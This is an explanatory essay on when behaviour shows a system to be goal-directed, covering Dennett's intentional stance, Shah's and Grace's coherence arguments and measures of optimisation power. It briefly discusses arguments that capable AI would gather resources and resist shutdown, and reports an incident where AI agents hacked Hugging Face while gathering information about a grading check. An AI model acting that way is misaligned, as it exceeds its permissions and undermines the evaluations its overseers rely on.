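# Inferring goal-directedness from behaviour: when is a system an optimiser?

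## What does it mean to say that a system pursues an objective?

People often explain behaviour by objectives. A dog scratches at the door because it wants to go out, and a driver turns left because the station is that way. Philosophers and researchers in artificial intelligence call behaviour *goal-directed* when an objective explains and predicts it well. An observer of an unfamiliar system often has to infer, mostly from its behaviour, whether it pursues an objective and which one. This is hard partly because any behaviour maximises some objective, so the conclusion depends heavily on what the observer assumed beforehand.

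Describing a system as pursuing an objective is more useful for some systems than for others. It doesn't help to say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, because we would still have to explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly. A thermostat is a borderline case. "If the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" both describe it well, and neither is much simpler than the other. For a chess program, the objective is the more useful description. The program's code may contain a vast list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it is trying to win" takes a few words and gives an opponent most of the information they need. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) makes roughly this comparison between a stone, a thermostat and a game-playing computer, using examples from the philosopher Daniel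 Dennett.

### Policies, programs and utility functions

A *policy* is a rule that gives a system's action, or the probability of each action, for every history of inputs it might receive. For example, a thermostat might read its sensor once an hour as either cold or warm, then set the boiler to on or off. If it responds only to the latest reading and never acts at random, it has four possible policies.

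A *program* is a procedure that produces a policy, and different programs can produce the same one. The thermostat might use a two-line table that turns the boiler on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. Or it might simulate the coming hour twice, once with the boiler on and once with it off, and choose the action that makes the room more comfortable. If the simulation is accurate, nobody could tell the two programs apart by watching the boiler.

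A *utility function* scores outcomes, or whole histories, by how well they meet an objective. For example, the score could be 1 if the room is comfortable at the end of the hour and 0 if it is not. *Expected utility* is the average score, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Suppose the sensor reads cold 40% of the time. A cold room becomes comfortable with probability 0.9 if the boiler runs and 0.1 if it stays off. A warm room is comfortable at the end of the hour with probability 0.3 if the boiler runs and 0.8 if it stays off. The ordinary policy, which runs the boiler only when the sensor reads cold, then has an expected utility of 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.84. The same calculation gives the expected utilities of the other policies.

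| When cold | When warm | Expected utility (comfort) | Expected utility (fuel saved) |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | 0.84 | 0.6 |
| on | on | 0.54 | 0 |
| off | off | 0.52 | 1 |
| off | on | 0.22 | 0.4 |

The last column uses a different utility function, which scores 1 for every hour the boiler stays off, and this changes the ranking. A policy is therefore *helpful* only relative to some objective. The figures also depend on the room, so the same policy would score differently in a draughtier house.

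Most systems act more than once, so Orseau and colleagues add up the utility of successive steps. They multiply each step's utility by a discount factor γ, a number below 1, once for every step that came before it, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, and if every hour starts afresh, the ordinary policy is worth 0.84 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 8.4.

### Whether, how strongly, and towards what

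Asking whether a system is goal-directed often combines three questions that have separate answers. The first is whether an objective explains the behaviour at all. It is not useful to describe a program that always plays the first legal move in alphabetical order as trying to win, even in the games it happens to win. The second is how strongly the system pursues its objective. A beginner and a grandmaster both play to win, but the grandmaster much more reliably chooses moves that help to do so. The third is what the objective is. In one variant of chess, the winner is the player who gets rid of all their pieces, and a program could be as strong at that game as another is at ordinary chess while aiming at nearly the opposite result.

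Some methods address only which goal a system has. Inverse reinforcement learning, a family of techniques for recovering a goal from observed actions, starts by modelling the system as a more or less rational planner. As Orseau and colleagues point out, that leaves open whether to treat the system as an agent at all. Being 90% sure that a system has a goal is also different from finding that it is 90% goal-directed, though the two are easy to confuse.

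Claims about a system's behaviour (its policy) are distinct from claims about its machinery (its program). The simulating thermostat compares outcomes before it acts, and the two-line table behaves identically without doing so. An *optimiser* is a system that itself steers towards an objective, whereas an optimised thing is one that something else selected or designed to do well by an objective. If an engineer picks the table because it keeps rooms comfortable, the table is an optimised thing. Whether it is also an optimiser is open to dispute, because it steers the temperature but never compares outcomes.

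The same gap appears in far more capable systems. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, contains a network that chooses a move directly from the board position. Orseau and colleagues note that this network plays at a high level even without the full program's search through future moves. We can predict its play well by assuming that it wants to win, but this does not show that the network looks ahead.

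### Dennett's stances

The best-known account of goal-directed behaviour starts with an outside observer. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, imagines someone who is playing chess against a computer and wants to predict its next move. From the *physical stance*, the player would trace the input energies through the circuits until the machine printed a reply. This would work in principle but take an absurd amount of labour. The physical stance is useful when a system breaks down, for example to predict that a computer full of flood water will not reply. From the *design stance*, the player would ignore the physics and follow the program's instructions, assuming that every part works as designed. But the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict in this way. The remaining option is to work out the best move, given the rules and the aim of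 the game, and expect the computer to make it.

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes how to predict an object's behaviour using the *intentional stance*. We treat the object as a rational agent, work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then work out which desires it ought to have. We then predict that it will act to further those desires in the light of those beliefs. The design stance assumes that a machine works as designed. The intentional stance also assumes that the design is good, so a weakness in the design can falsify the prediction. The prediction can be useful even if it doesn't single out one action. A typical chess position has very many legal moves but perhaps half a dozen reasonable ones, so the stance rules out most of the possibilities.

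Dennett considers the objection that the procedure works on everything. A lectern in a lecture room could be described as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting above all to stay there, and the lectern does stay put. Dennett replies that this description gives the audience no predictive power they lacked before, because they already knew what the lectern would do and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. With people, animals and chess computers, the stance often yields predictions that no other practical method can.

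A second objection to this answer is that what counts as "practical" seems to depend on the observer. An engineer who completely understands a thermostat has no need to talk about what it wants. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians so good at physics that they could predict human beings particle by particle, and asked whether people would then have no beliefs from the Martians' point of view. Dennett replies that an observer can choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it works is an objective fact, so the Martians would be missing something real. They could predict the exact finger movements of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares of General Motors. But they would overlook a pattern that supports predictions unless they also saw that countless other movements, by countless other people, would have had the same effect on the market.

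In his 1971 essay, Dennett claimed only that one can predict such systems by ascribing beliefs and desires to them, and set aside whether they really have any. In his 1981 essay, he held that any system this strategy predicts reliably is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer", and he treated the thermostat as a degenerate case.

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, is more reluctant to attribute a goal to a thermostat. Its switch closes when the temperature falls to 66 degrees and opens when it rises to 70, and this one mechanical account covers everything that "it tries to keep the room near 68 degrees" covers. Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* defends the view that an animal seeking food is different. The animal does so in many ways, in response to many kinds of sensory input, and the goal unites these behaviours, whereas physiology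 is unlikely to find anything that unites just them. Bennett's test seems the better guide to hard cases, because it requires the goal to add something to the best available mechanical account, and not merely to fit the behaviour.

In his 1971 essay, Dennett also said that the intentional stance is useful when the observer has reason to assume good design and the other stances are impractical. Suppose explorers find strange things moving and multiplying on a distant planet. If natural selection has been at work there, the explorers can ask what would help these creatures survive and reproduce, and ascribe goals accordingly. Dennett concedes that this reasoning is partly circular, because desires are those that would make the actions appropriate given the beliefs, and beliefs are those that would make the actions appropriate given the desires. The explorers can limit the circularity by drawing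 on the creatures' needs, the regularities in their behaviour, and the assumption that selection has designed them well. Much of the inference depends on that last assumption.

None of this establishes what is inside the system. Dennett distinguishes the pattern in behaviour, which the success of everyday prediction confirms, from the hypothesis that a matching pattern of sentence-like states in the brain produces it. He thought some version of that hypothesis would probably turn out true, but one can doubt it without doubting the pattern. One drawback of this separation, noted by a commenter on the online essay *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, is that if agency just *is* predictability from the intentional stance, it cannot explain why the behaviour is so predictable.

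### Five recurring properties

In his essays, Dennett does not specify how much better a prediction has to be, and he says little about what may count as a desire. Later writers, many of them concerned with AI safety, have tried to be more definite, and five properties recur in their accounts of goal-directedness.

- **Restricted goals.** Only some utility functions can count as goals, since a definition that admits all of them admits every system.
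- **Explanation.** The goal should explain and predict the behaviour better than a mechanical description does, and the advantage should grow as the system becomes more goal-directed.
- **Generalisation.** When circumstances change, a goal-directed system adapts its behaviour to keep pursuing the goal, where a habit would carry on as before.
- **Far-sightedness.** The system takes account of the long-term consequences of its actions, a requirement that comes almost entirely from writers on AI risk and that Dennett's thermostat fails.
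- **Efficiency.** The more goal-directed a system is, the less it wastes on the way to its goal, though it needs only a minimal ability to get there: a chess player who usually loses may still be playing to win.

### Odds and description length

To say that one explanation is better than another, an observer needs a way to score them. Bayes' rule supplies the arithmetic. The *odds* of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false; in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003), a racehorse with odds of 7 to 5 has a 7/12 chance of winning. In odds form the rule reads:

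posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are those the observer held before seeing the evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is. In *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, Yudkowsky (2016) considers a population with one sick patient for every four healthy ones, and a test that comes back positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy. The likelihood ratio is 3 to 1, so a positive result moves the odds of sickness from 1:4 to 3:4. That is a probability of 3/7, or about 0.43, so the patient is still more likely to be healthy.

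The same rule applies to chess. Suppose a position offers 30 legal moves, six of them good, and that a program playing to win picks one of the six at random while an aimless program picks any of the 30. Any particular good move has probability 1/6 under the first hypothesis and 1/30 under the second, a ratio of 5 to 1. Good moves in three such positions give a ratio of 125 to 1. An observer who began at 100 to 1 against "playing to win" ends at 5 to 4 in favour, while one who began at 10,000 to 1 against ends at 80 to 1 against.

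The prior therefore matters, and simplicity is one common basis for choosing it. The *description length* of something, also called its Kolmogorov complexity and written K, is the number of bits in the shortest program that specifies it. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, gives the example of a picture made of 900 black or white dots. Sending any such picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If the picture consists of regular black and white bars with a few stray dots, the sender can instead state the rule and list the exceptions. Suppose the rule takes 100 bits. Ten bits are enough to pick out one dot among 900, so a picture with nine stray dots needs about 190 bits. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description is shorter than the dot-by-dot version, whether or not anyone can find it. This qualification matters because no procedure can compute K for every case.

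A *simplicity prior* gives a program of L bits a probability proportional to 2 to the power of minus L. That power of two is the chance that a stream of random bits begins with the program, an interpretation that MathWorld, an online mathematics encyclopedia, includes in its account of the related idea of algorithmic probability. For example, ten coin flips spell out a given 10-bit program once in 1,024 tries on average. Switching between universal programming languages changes the probabilities by at most a constant factor, but that factor can be large enough to matter when the observer has seen little behaviour.

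Each bit of evidence then offsets one bit of program length. Suppose a 20-bit program predicts each of a system's actions exactly, while a 10-bit program gives each of two possible actions a probability of one half. The prior favours the shorter program by 1,024 to 1. Each action the longer program predicts correctly doubles its odds, so the two are level after ten actions, and the longer program leads by 8 to 1 after thirteen.

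## Why can any behaviour be described as maximising something?

A thermostat wired backwards turns the boiler off when the room is cold and on when the room is warm. If utility measures comfort, this is the worst of the four thermostat policies, with an expected utility of 0.22. But it is easy to write a utility function that makes it the best. The function gives 1 for every hour in which a thermostat does what the backwards one would do, and 0 for every other hour. The backwards thermostat then averages 1. A thermostat that always heats matches it only when the room is warm, and averages 0.6. One that never heats averages 0.4, and a correctly wired one averages 0.

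### The 1-or-0 utility function

The same trick works for any system. Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, gives it in general form, and mentions that others had used it before him. Take any policy, and let h stand for a history and a for an action:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

The policy used in the definition scores 1, the maximum, at every step, so no other policy can do better. With a discount factor of 0.9, its total score is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and any policy that ever acts differently scores less.

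The definition needs a small change for systems that can stop. Suppose a robot's policy switches it off at the third step, for a total of 3 points without discounting. Another policy that leaves the switch alone misses the third point but might then match the robot's policy for ten more steps and finish with 12. Scoring 0 for every step after the first departure from the robot's policy fixes this, because the other policy then gets only 2. Policies that act at random need a different change. If U assigns 1 to every action such a policy might take, the policy still gets the highest possible score, although other policies may tie with it.

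Shah's main example is a robot that constantly twitches, which he pictures as a random number generator wired to some motors. This robot perfectly maximises expected utility under the 1-or-0 function. So do an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with "A" and one that follows a table of randomly generated actions. Shah doesn't count any of these as goal-directed.

An observer has to know what a robot does before writing down a function that assigns 1 to that behaviour and 0 to everything else. Suppose the robot twitches left or right ten times. There are 1,024 possible sequences, each with its own function. After nine twitches, the observer can rule out 1,022 of these functions, and the remaining two differ only on the tenth twitch. If the observer began by treating all 1,024 as equally likely, the chance of a left twitch is still one half, so the first nine twitches haven't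 helped predict the tenth. Likewise, attributing to Dennett's lectern a wish to stay at the centre of the civilised world doesn't help predict what it will do. The ambiguity is worse if the system may also plan badly, because the observer then has to work out how much of its behaviour reflects its goal and how much reflects faulty planning.

Functions that fit the same past behaviour can also lead to different predictions about more than the next twitch. One reader of Shah's post suggested that a twitching robot might try to gain control of resources, since it couldn't twitch if it broke down. Shah agreed that a superintelligent agent trying to twitch as much as possible could be a threat. But motors connected to random numbers will not protect themselves. If they break, he said, the robot must have been maximising a function that assigned a score of 1 to breaking at that exact moment. "Make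 exactly these movements" and "twitch as much as possible" both fit a robot that has twitched all day, but only the second predicts that it will try to recharge when its battery runs low.

### States and histories

One remedy is to limit what a utility function can score. The 1-or-0 function scores the whole *history*, everything that has happened so far. A narrower kind scores only the *state* of the world at one moment.

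This restriction seems to rule some behaviour out. Richard Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, considers a traveller who goes from San Francisco to San Jose, then to Berkeley, then back to San Francisco, paying $50 for each leg. Suppose the traveller could have stayed put at any point. If utility depends only on the current city, each payment shows that the traveller prefers the next city to the one they are leaving, so U(San Jose) > U(San Francisco), U(Berkeley) > U(San Jose) and U(San Francisco) > U(Berkeley). Together these make U(San Francisco) greater than itself, which is impossible.

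Going round in circles is wasteful even for a traveller who plans ahead, say by putting up with B to reach C. Three days in whichever city is best are worth at least as much as one day in each, and staying there saves $150 in fares. The argument depends on the fares, because if travel were free and the cities equally good, going round in circles would be as good as anything else.

Many utility functions over histories fit the same trip. One assigns a point for being in B on days 1, 4 and 7, in C on days 2, 5 and 8, and in A on days 3, 6 and 9. Another assigns a point for each new view from the train. Some of these objectives are ordinary. A night watchman who walks from A to B to C and back to A, for example, is doing the job properly. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, makes the point with a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and pays again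 to fly home. The traveller wanted to visit Paris for a while and then come back, so the airline has not tricked anyone.

Many real goals cannot be defined over states of the world alone. Ngo imagines an author who wants at least one person to read their book every year for the next thousand years. The state of the world at any single moment may not contain enough information to determine whether the author has succeeded, because records of earlier readers can be lost or forged. Shah suggested to him another example, a musician who wants to play the whole of a great song. This musician would not be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest. Ngo thinks that the goals of people who care about following rules or acting virtuously are also better described in terms of histories than states.

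A further difficulty is that no state ever quite recurs. The traveller who gets back to San Francisco is slightly older, perhaps sunburnt, and remembers the trip. If a state includes all these details, the traveller went from A to B to C to some new state A′, and a utility function can rank A′ above C and C above A without contradiction. The restriction to states then excludes no sequence of choices. To call the trip a circle, an observer has to decide that the sunburn and the memories don't matter. People make such decisions all the time. For example, we call someone inconsistent if they refuse an ice cream and accept the same offer a second later, even though they now remember refusing. But the mathematics allows an agent to care enormously about that memory.

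An objective can fit every behaviour even when it may score only a narrow set of things. In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, each action leads to one definite next state, and only the state at a fixed final time has any value. If every final state has the same value, every policy is optimal. To rule out any behaviour, an observer must therefore restrict both what the objective may score and which scores are plausible.

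### Coherence arguments

These distinctions matter for a long-running dispute about advanced AI. *Coherence arguments* hold that an agent with inconsistent preferences will follow a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and does better in at least one situation. The usual example is the traveller, from whom a ticket seller could collect $150 per lap indefinitely.

Many of these arguments rely on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about preferences between lotteries. The theorem requires that an agent can compare any two lotteries and that its preferences never run in a circle. Small changes in probability must not cause sudden jumps in preference, and mixing two lotteries with the same third one must not change which the agent prefers. If an agent meets these four conditions, its choices match those of someone who gives each outcome a number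 and maximises the expected value. Ten numbers are then enough to determine the agent's preferences between the infinitely many lotteries over ten outcomes. But the outcomes can be anything, including states or whole histories, and they can be given any numbers. If the agent always knows what each action will lead to, there are no lotteries, and the theorem requires little more than a consistent ranking.

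Yudkowsky used coherence arguments to predict that a very capable AI would look to us like a maximiser of expected utility, because strong enough optimisation should remove any wasteful inconsistency that people could spot. Others argued further that such a maximiser would gather resources and resist being switched off. Shah accepts that the AI would look like a maximiser but denies that these behaviours follow, since the twitching robot is also a maximiser and is no threat to anyone.

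Shah argues that even a superintelligent system could, in principle, twitch. It might contain a part that predicts the future very accurately but has no effect on its actions. He "wholeheartedly" agrees that nobody would build such a system, but that is a fact about how people build machines and doesn't follow from any theorem about preferences.

He responds in the same way to the warning that a slightly wrong utility function could be catastrophic. Suppose a function scores each possible history 1 or 0, and wrongly gives a 1 to a history in which someone needlessly stubs a toe. The function is slightly wrong, but the only harm is a stubbed toe. The warning is convincing when the error concerns some high-level concept, such as whether people care that their experiences are real. Anyone who worries about that kind of error has already assumed that the system has a rather special kind of objective.

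AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy later reviewed the post and agreed with its central claim, but doubted that it answered anything Yudkowsky had said. Kosoy thought Yudkowsky meant only that if an agent is goal-directed, then expected-utility maximisation is the right mathematical model for it. Kosoy added that even this claim has little content without further limits on the utility function, and concluded that researchers should look for better assumptions. Kosoy was more sceptical that AI developers should do without goal-directed systems, since protection against dangerous AI might require systems that can make sophisticated long-term plans. Shah replied that he did not hold that view, or at least no longer did. He also wrote that, whatever Yudkowsky intended, he had seen readers take a stronger claim from Yudkowsky's talks and essays than the one Kosoy described.

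*There are no coherence theorems* (2023) later argued that the argument fails at its first step, because no theorem shows that agents must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. For example, an agent that cannot rank some of its options can still avoid exploitation if it remembers which options it has turned down and never accepts anything it considers worse than one of them. Critics of this rule reply that an agent rarely knows which choices are coming. It might turn down two options and later have to choose between a slightly worse version of each, which would force it to break the rule.

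### A force towards goals

Grace replies that Shah treats a question about probability as one about logic. Coherence may not rule out any behaviour, but it could still make some behaviours much more likely than others.

She also argues that rationalising a system's behaviour does not show that the system is coherent, because coherence depends on its actual preferences. Imagine two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is happy to sit there. The other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea, and neither person will give in. The cars look the same from outside, but the second will probably drive off once the argument is over.

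Grace's more realistic example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to one that costs $7 and adds morning classes, and finally accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for evening access, which the $5 membership already included. A utility function that assigns 1 to this sequence of choices and 0 to every other makes the sequence optimal. But if the program prefers the user to have a good membership and more money, and weighs the two differently from one choice to the next, it has a reason to change. Its makers have a similar reason to correct it, and less wasteful programs may replace it.

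Grace expects changes that make a system more coherent to leave it close to where it started. If a creature values a red ball at between ten and fifteen blue balls, it is more likely to settle on twelve than to start valuing one exact sequence of trades. It will also waste less, and so push harder towards what it already wanted. She concludes that coherence is a force towards goal-directed behaviour, of unknown strength. The force can't be overwhelming, because after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution people still violate expected-utility theory in some simple choices between lotteries. If a system has nothing like preferences, the force may not act on it at all.

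In a comment on Grace's essay, Ngo objected that nobody knows what it means for a real system to have the internal preferences she relies on. When she tries to say what counts as one, she falls back on a tendency to act in favour of certain outcomes, which is behaviour again. He compared expected utility to the health points of a character in a video game. One could prove theorems about health points, for instance that having more is always good, and they clearly have something to do with health. But a doctor who set out to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would not learn how livers work. I would put the difference this way:

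 the parked cars are persuasive because each contains two people who can tell us what they want, whereas an unfamiliar machine may have no parts that anyone can question in this way.

In the same discussion, Shah and Grace found that they disagreed less than it had seemed. Grace distinguished systems that *weakly* have goals, with some drive towards something at least some of the time, from those that pursue outcomes consistently and effectively. Shah agreed that coherence could push a system from weak goals to strong ones, though neither knew how strongly. He had meant that intelligence alone does not give a system even weak goals. Grace then wrote a summary, AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, which states that coherence does not logically require goal-directedness, and Shah approved it. Shah changed "imply" to "entail" in his own title. Rob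 Bensinger, another commenter, had suggested this because "imply" often means only "make likely" in everyday English.

Ronny Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, also accepts Shah's logic, but suggests that the missing link between coherence and goal-directed behaviour may be how far a utility function compresses the behaviour it explains.

### What training adds

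In 2026 a commenter on Shah's post defended the original argument by appealing to how AI systems are created. Suppose an agent will pay a penny to swap an apple for a cherry, another to swap the cherry for a banana, and a third to swap the banana for an apple. It ends up with its original apple and three cents less. Almost any training environment that grades later outcomes will penalise this behaviour, and natural selection penalises it in organisms in much the same way. An agent could in theory prefer histories full of circular trades to all others, but the commenter argued that training would eliminate such a preference.

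The commenter's example was a recent incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to MINT's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), investigators from the evaluation organisation METR found that the agents were gathering information about a grading check that OpenAI never ran. The commenter thought agents with arbitrary preferences over histories would have been too incoherent to carry out such an attack.

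Another commenter answered that the argument has two parts. The first is that the agent cares about outcomes, and the second is that a highly competent agent that cares about outcomes will do dangerous things, such as gather resources. Shah's point was only that the argument needs both. Training on outcomes is a good reason to believe the first part, and this commenter strongly expects powerful future systems to care almost exclusively about outcomes. But that premise is about training and does not follow from coherence.

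This answer seems right, because the effect of training depends on what the trainers grade. If they grade a robot on parcels delivered, it will soon stop driving in circles, but if they grade it on patrolling three doors, it will learn to drive in circles and get better at it with training.

A system's competence also doesn't show which kind of utility function fits it. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026) describes a trading program that copies a profit-maximising trader when the trader's choice would be legal and otherwise makes no trades. Its utility function scores actions, giving 1 for following this rule and 0 for breaking it, yet within the law the program can trade as well as the trader it copies. The essay treats the choice between such programs and pure profit-seekers as a practical matter. Profit is easier to grade, because a firm can count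 it every day while courts take far longer to decide whether a trade was legal, but firms have good reason to want programs that stay within limits.

Inferring an objective from behaviour therefore requires a premise about which objectives are plausible. Shah himself says that the argument works if we assume that an agent cares about something, probably something simple. Without such a premise, we can't rule out any goal constructed to fit the traveller's $150 lap. If we think travellers usually want to be somewhere in particular and to keep their money, the lap is strong evidence that this traveller is confused or is travelling for the sake of the journey.

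## What follows from assuming that a system was optimised?

An *optimisation prior* is the assumption, made before seeing any behaviour, that something selected, trained or designed the system to do well by some objective. An observer who knows where a system came from can often make this assumption. A household robot, for example, probably comes from a company that wanted it to be useful around the house. How much the assumption helps depends on how rarely a system would do well without being optimised. If the system is small enough, the observer can find this out by counting the possible systems that do well.

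### Counting the robot's policies

Imagine a household robot that can face eight situations, such as a spill on the floor or a ring at the door. In each, it can clean, fetch something, call its owner or wait, and exactly one of these actions is helpful. Because it always responds to the same situation in the same way, its policy is a list of eight choices, and there are 4⁸ = 65,536 possible policies.

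Only one of these policies is helpful in all eight situations. Another 24 fail exactly once, because the failure can occur in any of the eight situations and involve any of three unhelpful actions. So 25 policies are helpful in at least seven situations. The table continues the count. Its last column gives minus the base-2 logarithm of each share, so 16 bits corresponds to the chance of 16 fair coin flips all landing heads.

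| Helpful in at least | Policies | Share of all policies | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 situations | 1 | 0.0015% | 16 |
| 7 | 25 | 0.04% | 11.4 |
| 6 | 277 | 0.4% | 7.9 |
| 5 | 1,789 | 2.7% | 5.2 |
| 4 | 7,459 | 11.4% | 3.1 |
| 3 | 21,067 | 32% | 1.6 |
| 2 | 41,479 | 63% | 0.7 |

A random policy has a one in four chance of helping in each situation, so it helps in two of the eight on average. Luck also becomes less plausible as the list of situations grows. If there were 80 situations, helping in at least 70 would amount to more than 100 bits, compared with 11.4 bits for helping in at least seven of eight.

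The table would look the same for any objective that favours exactly one action in each situation, although different policies would be in the top rows. As with the 1-or-0 function, an observer who chooses the objective after watching the robot can always give it a score of 16 bits, so the count is informative only if the observer fixed the objective beforehand.

Hazen, Griffin and colleagues (2007), in *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity*, treat the general case of systems whose parts can combine in very many ways. They choose a function, find the share of all configurations that perform it at least as well as a given one, and take minus the base-2 logarithm of that share, as in the table's last column. Typically a small share of configurations performs the function well, a larger share performs it less well, and most do little or nothing.

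Hazen and colleagues give the example of a ten-letter message telling a fire department about a fire at the corner of Main Street and Maple Street. They guess that about 1,000 strings, such as FIREONMAIN, would bring a quick response to roughly the right place. There are 141 trillion ten-letter strings, so about one in 141 billion would work. They also measured the share directly in Avida, a software world whose "organisms" are small computer programs, and found that about one in 1,000 random programs of a hundred or more instructions could perform some logical or arithmetic task at least once. In RNA, they report, strands that bind ten times as strongly to the molecule GTP are about a thousand times as rare.

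Wong, Cleland and colleagues (2023), in *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*, likewise write that only a "minute fraction" of configurations usually reaches a given degree of function. They stress that the number depends on the function, so an enzyme that scores highly for one reaction scores close to zero for most others. They also concede that nobody can calculate it for most systems of interest, because doing so would require knowing how well every possible configuration performs.

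These examples concern strings, programs and molecules rather than a robot's policies, and they do not show that every objective is hard to meet. For example, 65,532 of the robot's policies satisfy the objective "don't do the same thing in all eight situations", so meeting it is almost no evidence of anything.

### Optimisation power

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, uses the same formula to measure how strongly something has steered the world. The observer ranks the possible outcomes by preference, counts those at least as good as the one that happened, and divides by the total. The *optimisation power*, in bits, is minus the base-2 logarithm of this share. As MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023) note in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, the second best of eight outcomes scores 2 bits, because two outcomes in eight are at least that good. If the outcomes are not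 equally likely by default, the observer replaces the share with the default probability of an outcome at least as good as the actual one. If an action's results are uncertain, the observer can average the bits over them. Yudkowsky also suggests ranking whole plans by their expected utility, which is close to what the robot's table does.

The result depends heavily on the default. Suppose calling the owner is the helpful response in all eight situations. If every policy is equally likely by default, a robot that always calls earns 16 bits. But robots without any useful design may tend to get stuck on one action. If each of the four actions is equally likely, a quarter of these stuck robots will always call the owner, so the same behaviour earns only 2 bits.

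It is often unclear which default is right. In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a commenter pointed out that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. A default that reflected this would have to include most of what makes some tasks harder than others, which is close to what the measure was supposed to determine. Another objection was that an optimiser seems to lose its power as an observer understands it better, since its successes stop being surprising. A defender answered that the measure is based on how surprising the result would be if there were no optimiser, so understanding the optimiser doesn't make it less of one.

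That defence requires the observer to imagine the world without the optimiser, which can be difficult. *Meaning and Agency*, an essay quoted in the comments on *Optimisation Measures* (2023), considers a passenger whose friend is driving them to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The passenger expects to reach the airport by some route, because they believe their friend is competent. An obvious default for comparison is that the car turns at random at every junction. To construct this default, the passenger has to forget the friend's competence and keep everything else they know, so they must already have decided which part of the world is the agent. The essay concludes that the measure is better for checking a guess about where an agent is than for finding one. This seems right, and it seriously limits the measure's use on unfamiliar systems.

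A separate objection is that a ranking does not show how much better one outcome is than another. *Optimisation Measures*, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's follow-up, gives an example with three outcomes that are equally likely by default and have utilities 0, 3 and 4. One action guarantees the middle outcome, for an expected utility of 3. Another gives an even chance of the best or the worst, for an expected utility of 2. The safe action scores 0.58 bits, because the default probability of doing at least that well is two thirds. The gamble scores 1.58 bits when it succeeds and none when it fails, an average of 0.79, so it has higher optimisation power despite its lower expected utility.

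One might try to fix this by taking the sizes of the utilities into account. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel considered a version that measures each outcome's utility relative to that of the worst possible outcome, but it is sensitive to outcomes that never happen. In the example above, achieving the best outcome would score 0.81 bits. Adding a fourth outcome with a utility of −1,000 and no chance of occurring would raise that score to 1.58 bits.

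They then asked whether any measure could do better, and set six conditions. The measure should vary smoothly, and stay the same if someone multiplies every utility by a positive number or adds a constant to all of them. It should be zero when an action leaves expected utility unchanged, and higher for actions with higher expected utility. The score of a mixture of two actions should be the weighted average of their scores. Measures that satisfy all six conditions exist, but they proved that any such measure is just expected utility with a different zero and unit, so it adds little to the utility function it came from.

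Scott Garrabrant's proposal, described in the same post, drops the condition about mixtures. It uses the smallest change to the default probabilities that gives an expected utility at least as high as the action's. The size of the change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure in bits of how far one set of probabilities is from another. In the example, the default expected utility is 2.33. The smallest change that raises it to 3 moves the probabilities of the worst, middle and best outcomes from one third each to 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2.

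| Action | Expected utility | Yudkowsky's measure | Garrabrant's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle outcome for certain | 3 | 0.58 bits | 0.14 bits |
| Even chance of best or worst | 2 | 0.79 bits | −0.02 bits |

The gamble's score is now negative because it does worse than the default. For such a gamble, Garrabrant's measure is the negative of the change needed to get back to the default expected utility.

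Alex Altair, who has tried to define optimisation using rankings alone, does not think Yudkowsky's measure needs this repair. Altair holds that only agents need utilities, because they have to choose between uncertain prospects. Natural selection can move a population up a ranking without weighing prospects. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) replies that most real environments are uncertain, at least to us, so anyone who wants to compare two optimisers will need numerical values. Altair's distinction may be useful for describing a process, but it is less helpful to an owner choosing between a robot that reliably does fairly well and one that is either superb or disastrous.

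The measure also does not show how hard the optimiser had to work. Commenters on Yudkowsky's post objected that it leaves out the number of attempts, and that finding the highest peak among many hills seems more impressive than climbing a single hill, even if both summits are equally rare. Yudkowsky replied that effort depends on who is searching, because a problem that one mind cannot solve may need only a short program in another. He meant to measure only how small a target the optimiser hit, and he reserved the word "intelligence" for hitting small targets efficiently in many different domains.

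### From helpful responses to a design

Yudkowsky says that optimisation power "plugs directly into Bayesian updating", because it measures how surprising such a good outcome would be without an optimiser. A commenter objected that this is the mistake people make with p-values. Bayes' rule requires the probability of the outcome that occurred, but the measure uses the probability of any outcome at least as good. Suppose we know that any optimiser in the area would achieve at least 100 bits. A 10-bit outcome is then evidence against an optimiser, even though an outcome at least that good would happen by chance only once in 1,024 times.

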